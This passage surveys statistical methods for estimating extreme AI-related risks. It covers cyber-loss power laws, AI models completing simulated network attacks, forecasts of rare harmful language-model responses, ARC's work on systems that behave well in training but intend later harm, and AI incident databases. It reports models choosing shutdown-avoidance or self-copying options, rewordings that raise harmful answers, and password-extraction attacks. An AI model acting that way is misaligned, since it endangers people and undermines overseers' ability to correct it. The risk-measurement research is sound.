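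Grilo had separately fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes from the prediction website Metaculus, and estimated a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction would cause extinction before 2100. Michael replied that this model would hardly affect the total risk estimate, even for someone 99% confident in it. Giving the remaining 1% to a model with a 6% risk adds 0.06%, fifteen times Grilo's figure. Grilo answered that a power law should, if anything, overstate the risk, because it does not cap deaths at the world population. But that holds only if large disasters are scaled-up versions of small ones.

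Grilo's argument assumes that AI disasters of all sizes come from one process, so that the frequency of large ones can be estimated from the frequency of small ones. It also assumes that the exponent for wars applies to AI, although there is no record of large AI disasters to estimate one from. Michael has to assume a threshold, where an AI too weak to kill everyone would rarely kill hundreds of millions, and one strong enough to kill hundreds of millions would usually have both the ability and a reason to kill everyone. The 6% can then be supported only by arguments about what such an AI would be able and inclined to do.

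A series of AI disasters that each killed millions would be evidence against Michael's view, which holds that such a series is very unlikely. Its absence wouldn't show which view is right, because both Grilo and Michael expect it. Grilo thinks the risk is low at every size, while Michael thinks the first disaster on that scale would probably also be the last.

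## Cyberattacks and data breaches

Researchers who estimate the risk of cyber catastrophes assume, as Grilo does, that small and large events come from one process, but they have enough recorded events to test this at least partly. Cyber losses also resemble AI-enabled harm more closely than any other losses on record, because people usually cause them on purpose and through software, and a flaw in one widely used program can hurt thousands of organisations at once.

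### A power law for cyber catastrophes

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that each harmed many organisations and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The table shows the costliest of these events for each year that had any.

| Year | Costliest event | Loss (billions of 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Chernobyl | 2.3 |
| 1999 | Melissa | 2.9 |
| 2000 | ILOVEYOU | 32.3 |
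| 2001 | Klez | 39.6 |
| 2003 | SoBig | 73.0 |
| 2004 | MyDoom | 72.8 |
| 2007 | Storm Worm | 17.5 |
| 2008 | Conficker | 15.9 |
| 2013 | CryptoLocker | 1.0 |
| 2017 | NotPetya | 13.0 |
| 2023 | MOVEit | 1.0 |
| 2024 | CrowdStrike | 1.7 |

The list has no events for the other 15 years up to 2024, so those years have no yearly maximum to fit. Many of the amounts are also rough. For ten events, Johansmeyer found only one estimate or several nearly identical ones, and called the choice of a figure for the Chernobyl virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

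Only six of the 24 events happened in the last decade, which *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) considers too few to fit any distribution. A rough calculation supports this. The standard error of a tail exponent α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. If α is 0.74, six events give a standard error of 0.30, so values from 0.14 to 1.34 are within two standard errors. Over that range, events ten times as large could be anywhere from 1.4 to 22 times as rare.

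Henderson and colleagues therefore added smaller events, which they call "cyber kittens" because insurers shorten "catastrophe" to "cat". These are events that hurt at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion. No public list of them exists, so the researchers built one from cyber insurance claims filed from 2020 to 2024:

1. Google's Gemini language model read the description of each claim and labelled it as either a one-off loss or part of a wider event.
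2. For each claim in the second group, the model named the event. The researchers then merged different names for the same event and dropped events with a single victim. More than 150 events remained, based on over 5,000 claims.
3. They measured the size of an event by the number of organisations that filed a claim, giving each claim more weight in years with fewer claims. They did not use the insurers' payments, because these leave out the deductible and stop at the policy limit.
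4. They fitted a power law to the sizes and tested the fit.

To check the labels, the researchers read 300 claims from each group. They found four errors among the claims the model had assigned to wider events and none among the one-off losses. The number of victims was also a reasonable guide to cost, since the four events from Johansmeyer's list that the claims covered ranked first, second, third and seventh by number of victims.

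The test compared the real data with artificial data drawn from the fitted power law. About 52% of the artificial datasets matched their own fitted curves worse than the real data matched its curve. The researchers would have doubted the power law only if that share had been below 10%. A power law is therefore plausible, but the test doesn't rule out alternatives. A log-normal and a power law that bends downward at large sizes both fitted slightly better on average, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

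The researchers report an exponent of 1.74 for the density, so α is 0.74 and ξ is about 1.35. Events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, and the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. They refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and calculated return periods for events larger than MOVEit. MOVEit was a 2023 data theft through a file-transfer program, and it had more victims than any other event in the claims data.

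| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| 100 times | 205.9 | 621.0 |
| 250 times | 474.1 | 1,904.4 |

Henderson and colleagues value a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion, rounding up from the costliest of the four. On that basis, they expect a $200 billion loss about once in 206 years. They consider such a loss manageable for insurers because two natural disasters in the last twenty years have cost more.

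This estimate understates the risk because it averages return periods from fits that disagree widely. If one fit gives 10 years and an equally plausible one gives 400, the average is 205 years, but the average yearly chance is about 5%, or once in 20 years. Even if the true return period is 206 years, the event has a 22% chance of happening within fifty years. An event with a 5% chance over the same period has a return period of 975 years. With an α of 0.74 and a MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, that event would be about 1,600 times the size of MOVEit, or roughly $3 trillion.

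The dollar figures also assume that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. If losses grew only as the 0.8 power of that number, for example, an event with 100 times as many victims would cost about 40 times as much, and α for losses would be about 0.93.

### Whether small and large events belong together

Henderson and colleagues assume that the smaller events and the catastrophes share one distribution. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is consistent with this. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. No attacker was involved, and the outage had the third-highest number of victims in the claims data. Smaller suppliers fail in similar ways but have fewer customers, so the outage could well be a larger version of a common event. Its cost is less certain. Johansmeyer chose an estimate of $1.7 billion over one of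 $5.4 billion because the higher figure conflicted with insurers' own estimates of their losses.

NotPetya fits the assumption less well. In June 2017 attackers hid this destructive program in updates to Ukrainian tax software. It then spread by itself inside company networks and reached at least 65 countries, so the number of customers of the tax software did not limit its reach. Johansmeyer uses the White House's estimate of $10 billion in damage, or $13 billion in 2025 dollars, while the research organisation RAND gives a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. None of the four catastrophes in the claims data spread by itself. A curve fitted to 2020–2024 may therefore be of little use for estimating damage from such programs, just as a fit dominated by winter floods was of little use for estimating summer floods on the Ahr.

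Johansmeyer's list allows a rough test of the fitted power law, under which events that cost at least $20 billion should happen about once in 28 years. The list covers 28 years and contains five: ILOVEYOU, Klez, Yaha, SoBig and MyDoom. All of them spread from computer to computer, mostly by email. If one event is expected, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 270. But all five happened between 2000 and 2004, and the absence of any since then agrees well with the fit.

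One explanation is that the process changed. Johansmeyer suggests that security improved as the internet matured. Another is that the early estimates are too high. Several come from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. If the process changed, the fit could hold for today's supplier failures but fail to account for a return of self-spreading programs.

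Henderson and colleagues think their power law may overstate the largest losses, because people react. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers, though this helps only if the news travels faster than the attack. Johansmeyer adds that cyber damage is easier to reverse than hurricane damage, which leaves tens of thousands of separate places to repair. Both are good reasons to expect losses above some size to be rarer than the power law predicts, but neither establishes what that size is.

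### Whether data breaches were growing

Johansmeyer's early events do not show whether the distribution of losses stays the same over time. Researchers had already disagreed about this in the simpler case of data breaches, where personal records held by a single organisation are stolen or accidentally exposed. The size of a breach is the number of records involved, which is easier to estimate than a loss in dollars.

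Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. The number of breaches grew faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes was the same before and after. Above about 70,000 records, it followed a power law with an α of 0.7 ± 0.1. Maillart and Sornette could therefore describe the risk as a changing rate multiplied by a fixed size distribution, as Clauset and Woodard did for terrorist attacks. Because α is so low, the largest breach in a bigger sample is usually much larger, and ten times as many breaches expose about 25 times as many records in total. Breaches can therefore appear to be getting more severe when only their number has increased.

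Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, suspected that chance variation in heavy-tailed data was behind the alarming reports from security companies. They fitted more than twenty distributions to the sizes of 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to September 2015. Only the log-normal passed their test of fit for the breaches as a whole, although the largest breaches departed from it. When they let the centre of the distribution and the daily number of breaches vary with time, the best model in both cases was one with no change. The same was true for breaches of at least 500,000 records. One report had described a rise in exposed records that, after a correction, came to 282% in a single year. In simulations with no underlying trend, a rise that large occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

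Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, analysed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records worldwide between January 2007 and April 2015 and reached a different conclusion. They agreed that the number of large breaches was stable, at about 76 a year. But when they let the tail exponent change with time, it fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. If breach size had no upper limit, that fall would raise the chance that a large breach exceeds ten million records from about 5% to 14%.

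The two teams used different data and looked for different changes. Edwards and colleagues allowed the centre of the distribution to change, while Wheatley and colleagues allowed the slope of its tail to change, which can affect the largest events without affecting typical ones. The evidence for a heavier tail was moderate, with α falling by an estimated 0.025 per year (standard error 0.01).

Wheatley and colleagues also estimated a maximum breach size by applying the threshold method to the logarithms of the sizes. They found a clearly negative ξ, which implied a limit of about 200 million records in 2015, and they expected this limit to grow by half within five years. They warned that the limit might not hold if a new kind of event appeared, and pointed out that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users.

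That limit soon proved too low. In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed a theft of data from at least 500 million accounts, and in October 2017 it announced that an earlier theft had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. Edwards and colleagues had set no limit, but a rough calculation from their fitted parameters gives only about a 3% chance of an American breach of at least 500 million records in the three years from September 2015. They had estimated a 25.7% chance of one with at least 80 million records. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which affected about 147 million people, also exceeded that size.

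Yahoo's thefts took place in 2013 and 2014, within the period that both teams studied, but neither team could include them because they were not yet public. Such delays make any record show too few events in its latest years. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, corrected for these delays in three databases and found that the number of cyber events was growing faster than the raw data suggested, while losses per event had shifted toward smaller sizes. Their revised version (2023) reported exponential growth in malicious events over two decades. A later revision found instead that financial losses from malicious events had shifted toward larger sizes since 2018, and that the tail of the loss distribution had stayed heavy throughout.

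*Time dynamics of cyber risk* looks for dates at which the distribution changed. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) instead uses a threshold model whose parameters can depend on covariates, so different kinds of event can have different tails. Some recent changes have been for the better. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Cyber Risk and Insurance Landscape* reports that the severity of claims at the insurer Allianz Commercial fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025, and large claims became about 30% less frequent. Allianz credits large companies' spending on security.

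### What AI changes

The latest event in both Johansmeyer's list and the claims data is from 2024. Since then, AI systems have become able to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that the first model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models had completed a much harder one.

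The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

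Results like these matter for the frequency of attacks because skilled labour has limited how many attacks people can attempt. An attacker who can replace days of expert work with cheap computing can try many more targets. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent this, and the institute had switched them off for the test. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found these models 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability.

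If multi-victim events became ten times as common and their sizes followed the same power law, with an α of 0.74, the loss with any given chance of being exceeded in a year would be about 22 times as large. The distribution of sizes may also change. Both Astra models found routes into the network that nobody had planted. If models can also find unknown flaws in widely used software, attackers could exploit one flaw against many organisations before the software's maker fixes it. They could also move through each network faster than staff can react, which would weaken the feedback that Henderson and colleagues expect to limit losses. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so the tail of the distribution could become heavier or lighter overall.

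Rapid change in AI capability is a problem for any fit to past losses. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Insurers need years to collect enough claims for a fit, and by then the models used in the latest attacks will be very different from those used in the first. The claims would also have to state whether attackers used AI, as AI incident databases try to do.

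The test does not provide a loss figure to fill this gap. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only for that network under those conditions. The network had no security team to detect and stop the intrusion, and a setup error gave the model a head start. It also had no customers, revenue or backups, which largely determine what an attack costs. To estimate losses from the success rate, an analyst would need to know how many real networks attackers would try, how often defenders would stop them, how many organisations each successful attack would affect and how long recovery would take. Past claims can help with the last two, but only for attacks that people carried out without such models.

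## Rare failures of a single language model

A developer can send a language model thousands of queries in a day and repeat any of them as often as necessary, whereas insurers wait years for enough claims to fit a distribution. This has let researchers apply extreme value theory directly to AI systems. They test a model on a small set of queries and estimate how bad its worst response will be across the millions or billions of queries it will receive in use.

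### Extrapolating from test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether one response was harmful. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000, that request has a p of 0.0001. These estimates can show how close the model came to failing even when a test produces no failures.

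The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries, drawn at random from the kind of queries expected in deployment.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, although p can't exceed 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Roughly i out of every m queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest, which gives an estimate of S, the share of queries above each score. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
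4. Find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p_n = exp[−exp(−ψ_n)]. This is the forecast of the highest p among n queries.

The calculation is a threshold method with queries in place of years. Assuming a straight line in step 3 sets the shape parameter ξ to zero, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate ξ from ten points, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail bends. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by an analogy, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law with longer training, and picking the most dangerous of many queries is, like training, a kind of optimisation.

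As an invented example, suppose 1% of the test queries have p above one in a million, and the fitted line has a = −5 and b = −17.7.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 245 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 9 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each would probably see no failure, but a million queries should include one that produces a failure about one time in nine. This forecast is sensitive to the slope a, which could easily be off by a third when the line is fitted to only ten points. With an error of that size, a line through the same value at 1,000 queries could give a forecast anywhere from 1 in 22 to 1 in 3.

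Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n responses fails, which is 1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n). This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a failure. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, give a 63% chance of at least one failure, the same as the chance of a 100-year flood in a century.

### How well the forecasts did

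Most of the tests concerned instructions for making or handling 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them were to give one particular harmful answer. In other tests, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

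They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true values for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one failure. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The simpler log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| What they forecast | Error of the straight-line method | Error of the log-normal |
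|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of queries with p above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts with p above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The error of 1.7 for harmful instructions is a factor of 50, and much of it comes from a minority of very inaccurate forecasts. For the highest p, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of well over 100 on average. The small errors for misaligned choices are partly due to easy cases, in which at least one test prompt had already made the misaligned option the more likely one. Without those cases, the error for the highest p was 0.19.

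The researchers could check these forecasts repeatedly, unlike the other extrapolations discussed so far. Clauset and Woodard made one forecast of terrorism, and data from the following ten years could barely distinguish between their models. Jones and colleagues could draw new test and deployment sets from the same unchanging model whenever they wanted. But their checks only covered extrapolations by a factor of 10 to 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking it would cost too much.

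Measuring p was also a weak point, because the probability of one fixed sentence leaves out all the other ways to give the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 or 500 whole responses per query, and the forecasts remained accurate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to make such measurements with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as testing the original model directly. They altered the model's internal activity so that it often produced harmful responses, sampled from it, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

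Their results also show that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely response. When it produced 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

### When deployment differs from the test

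Jones and colleagues assume stationarity, meaning that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the model stays the same. They increased only the number of queries and did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, though they warn that adversaries adapt and users find new applications.

The forecast can fail even without such a change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where p is the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. They split the prompts at random into test and deployment sets, and the forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven models they examined.

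Schwarzer and Niekum say this can happen because the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, or because deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set happens to lack. In the invented example, suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such query, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would then be a highest p of 1 in 32 and about 0.2 failures in total. In fact, about ten of those queries would use the trick, and there would be about five failures. Fitting a different curve would not help, because the test scores contain no trace of the trick. The Ahr gauge record had the same defect before 2021, but a developer can at least draw more test queries.

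Schwarzer and Niekum also show that fitting a line to ten points tends to make the forecast too high when the tail is straight. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts for harmful instructions were too low only 34% of the time. The upward bias is not a dependable safety margin, because a rare kind of query can easily outweigh it.

New users and adversaries make rare failures harder to forecast because they change how common each kind of query is. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. When the test set contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password and deployment contained the stronger ones, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that, once deployment is large enough, two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount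 in their highest scores. Showing that a test set resembles real use overall therefore doesn't establish that it is representative in the tail.

Simply rewording a request can help an adversary get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 670. The forecast assumes that queries are drawn at random, which isn't true when someone keeps rewording a request and reuses whatever works.

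Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries, but under favourable conditions. They put 30% of the rewordings in the test set and the other 70% in the deployment set, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had a rewording in the test set. The deployment set was also little more than twice as large as the test set.

Giving a language model tools changes both how it can fail and how often. A model that can run code or send messages may cause harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. A forecast for single replies doesn't cover such failures. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and left longer interactions to future work.

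Updating the model can change the tail completely. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model so that its highest scores would follow the line more closely. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of leaking the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging as a safety method, although they tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. But a test of the old model may be of no use for the new one. A developer can repeat the test after each update, whereas nobody can rerun a century of floods, but a forecast for the next twenty years would have to cover models that don't exist yet.

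One response to these problems is to state exactly which queries a probability refers to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution, keep those with the most extreme responses, create variations on them and repeat. They then multiply the fractions kept in each round to estimate a probability. If each of four rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final group has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They applied this method to extremely long or repetitive responses. The estimated probabilities differed substantially between prompt distributions as well as between models, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. OpenAI has tested models on conversations like those in deployment, but Eshra and colleagues say this approach becomes imprecise when failures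 are rare enough.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Both importance sampling and the method of Eshra and colleagues need to find some failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this may be impossible for the failures that matter most. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm. Testers can search for inputs that lead to such a suggestion and train the assistant not to respond that way. If they find no such inputs, they still don't know whether the probability of a harmful suggestion is one in a billion or zero.

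The proposal is to estimate the probability from the network's internal structure instead. Suppose a catastrophic suggestion requires twenty internal features to be active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 1%. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on detecting such correlations.

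The simplest version describes the typical activity in one layer of the network, calculates what that implies for the next layer, and continues to the output. The Alignment Research Center considers this version fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the layers are related. For example, one layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next might compute it again and compare the two. The two answers always match, but an estimate that treats them as independent coin flips gives a 50% chance of a match.

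The experimental results so far are modest. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen word or word fragment the top prediction of very small models. They used more than four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 runs of the model per estimate, extrapolating from the model's internal activity was better than plain sampling but usually worse than importance sampling.

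*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved on the earlier internal method, again with small models. The new method was usually more accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. The older one could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. Someone who wants an upper bound on risk might reasonably prefer that bias.

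The Alignment Research Center is especially concerned about an AI system that behaves well during training because it intends to cause harm later. Such a system would probably make a rare mistake, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour during testing would be tiny but still higher than that of a harmless system. A rough estimate of this probability might be enough to tell the two apart. However, the system could also misbehave only on an input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Looking inside the network removes the need to find a failing input, but an analyst still has to specify which inputs the system will receive. The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimates could eventually use all the information the system has about its future inputs, but has no method for this yet.

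### From the probability of a failure to its severity

All these methods estimate how likely a failure is but do not measure how serious it would be. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored the severity of each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention) in steps of 0.5. Wang borrowed a formula from seismology in which the number of errors at or above severity m is proportional to 10^(−bm). A smaller b means severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

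Models with similar error rates often had different slopes. With severity scores based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but their values of b were 0.66 and 1.12. With each additional point of severity, errors become about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

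The number of pairs that differ is less certain, partly because it depends on who scores the answers. Scores from language models gave 31 pairs instead of 85. The threshold also matters, as it does for terrorist attacks. With those scores, Wang's procedure fitted DeepSeek-V3.2's slope to all of its errors but Ministral-14B's only to errors of 2.5 or more. When every model had the same threshold, 22 to 38 pairs differed at thresholds from 1.5 to 2.5, but only two differed at 3.

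Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. The slopes were similar on average for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. So a forecast can fail when the overall error rate changes under new conditions, even if the shape of the tail stays the same.

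Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed, but only in the sense that severe errors are more common than in an exponential distribution. Scores capped at 4 can't have a heavy tail like those of wars or cyber losses. An invented court ruling scores close to 4 whether a lawyer notices it in time or a client loses a case because of it.

The forecasts of harmful instructions have a similar limit. Even if p reaches its maximum of 1, so that the model always gives the harmful answer, one person might ignore that answer while another uses it to kill people. Jones and colleagues' method can help estimate how many such answers a model will give, but not the tail exponent of the resulting deaths or financial losses. That exponent depends on what people do with the answers and has to be estimated from recorded harms.

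## Building a series of yearly maxima from AI incident records

To estimate that exponent, or anything else about the tail, an analyst needs the sizes of past AI incidents, or at least of the largest one each year. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but mainly to help developers and governments learn from failures, and many entries include no size usable in a fit.

### What the databases collect

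The AI Incident Database grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, but several often describe the same incident. In October 2025, 5,300 reports described about 1,200 incidents (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

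The database accepts alleged as well as proven harm, and near misses as well as actual damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares other definitions, which are narrower in some ways and broader in others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, but its list of harms includes breaches of labour and intellectual property law.

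The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects news stories and uses AI to label each event as an incident or a hazard, which is something that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026 the hazards included a warning about AI from the UN's human rights chief and an interview with the head of Anthropic. Such entries have no size. The monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, but its total is not stable. According to the OECD, the total was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026 and about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September.

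The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them and rate their severity.

### Counts that keep changing

The number of recorded incidents has risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, lists a record 362 incidents for 2025. According to the security website RockCyber, the previous edition listed 233 for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. MIT's counts are higher, according to *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026), a news article about a study by the insurer Allianz.

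| Year | AI Index | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 (calculated from the increase) | 179 |
| 2024 | 233 | 307 |
| 2025 | 362 | 453 |

Both columns draw on the AI Incident Database. Late additions probably explain much of the gap, because the editors keep adding incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's editor, lists all 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Of these, 91 have dates in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 in earlier years, while four have no date.

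The database had added 108 incidents from the previous November to January and 109 from February to April. By 19 September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697, according to the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, about 79 more than seven weeks earlier. These figures show how fast the editors are working, but they do not give a 2026 total comparable to the 453 for 2025.

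Where people search also affects the counts. After reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton went back through the country's news for earlier cases, which produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents in the summer of 2026. In the spring, Atherton had searched news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe and found fake medical advertisements from 2024. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

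### Severity ratings

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* covers 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. A language model reads the reports on an incident and rates each kind of harm on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT warns that the reports vary in quality and that the model's ratings sometimes differ from those of experts.

Experts also disagree. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' later consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. That supports using a model to save labour, but it doesn't make the ratings precise, and ten incidents are too few to establish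 how reliable the ratings are.

Even perfectly accurate ratings would be unsuitable for a GEV fit. The five levels rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are, so a catastrophic incident could be twice as bad as a severe one or a thousand times as bad. The scale also stops at catastrophic, so once one year has a catastrophic incident, no later year can have a higher maximum. The ratings therefore can't distinguish among the worst incidents, which matter most for estimating the tail. An analyst can use the ratings to find candidates for each year's maximum, but then has to look up the financial loss or number of deaths from each one.

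The databases also leave out harm that builds up gradually, so a series of maxima drawn from them can at best describe sudden harm. MIT gives job losses as an example of the gradual harm they omit. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the database defines an incident as a single event, so something like a slow decline in critical thinking is unlikely to appear.

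### Two tentative series

The next two tables give trial series of yearly maxima, first for money and then for deaths. The narrow definition requires a single event and a reported link to a system that learned from data, such as a voice cloner or a driver-assistance system. The link is often only an allegation. The broad definition also includes simpler automation, long-running schemes, groups of frauds and legal settlements. A dash means that no case with a stated size turned up, though harm may still have occurred that year. Amounts are in US dollars.

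| Year | Largest loss, narrow definition | Who gave the figure | Larger loss, broad definition | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | Knight Capital's trading software, $460 million | US Securities and Exchange Commission |
| 2013 | – | – | Dutch childcare benefits affair, about $900 million | Calculated from the compensation promised |
| 2014–2015 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | – | – | Australia's Robodebt, about $550 million | Federal Court of Australia |
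| 2017 | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | Automated trading system K1, over $20 million | The investor, in a lawsuit | – | – |
| 2019 | Cloned voice of an executive, $0.24 million | The victim's insurer | – | – |
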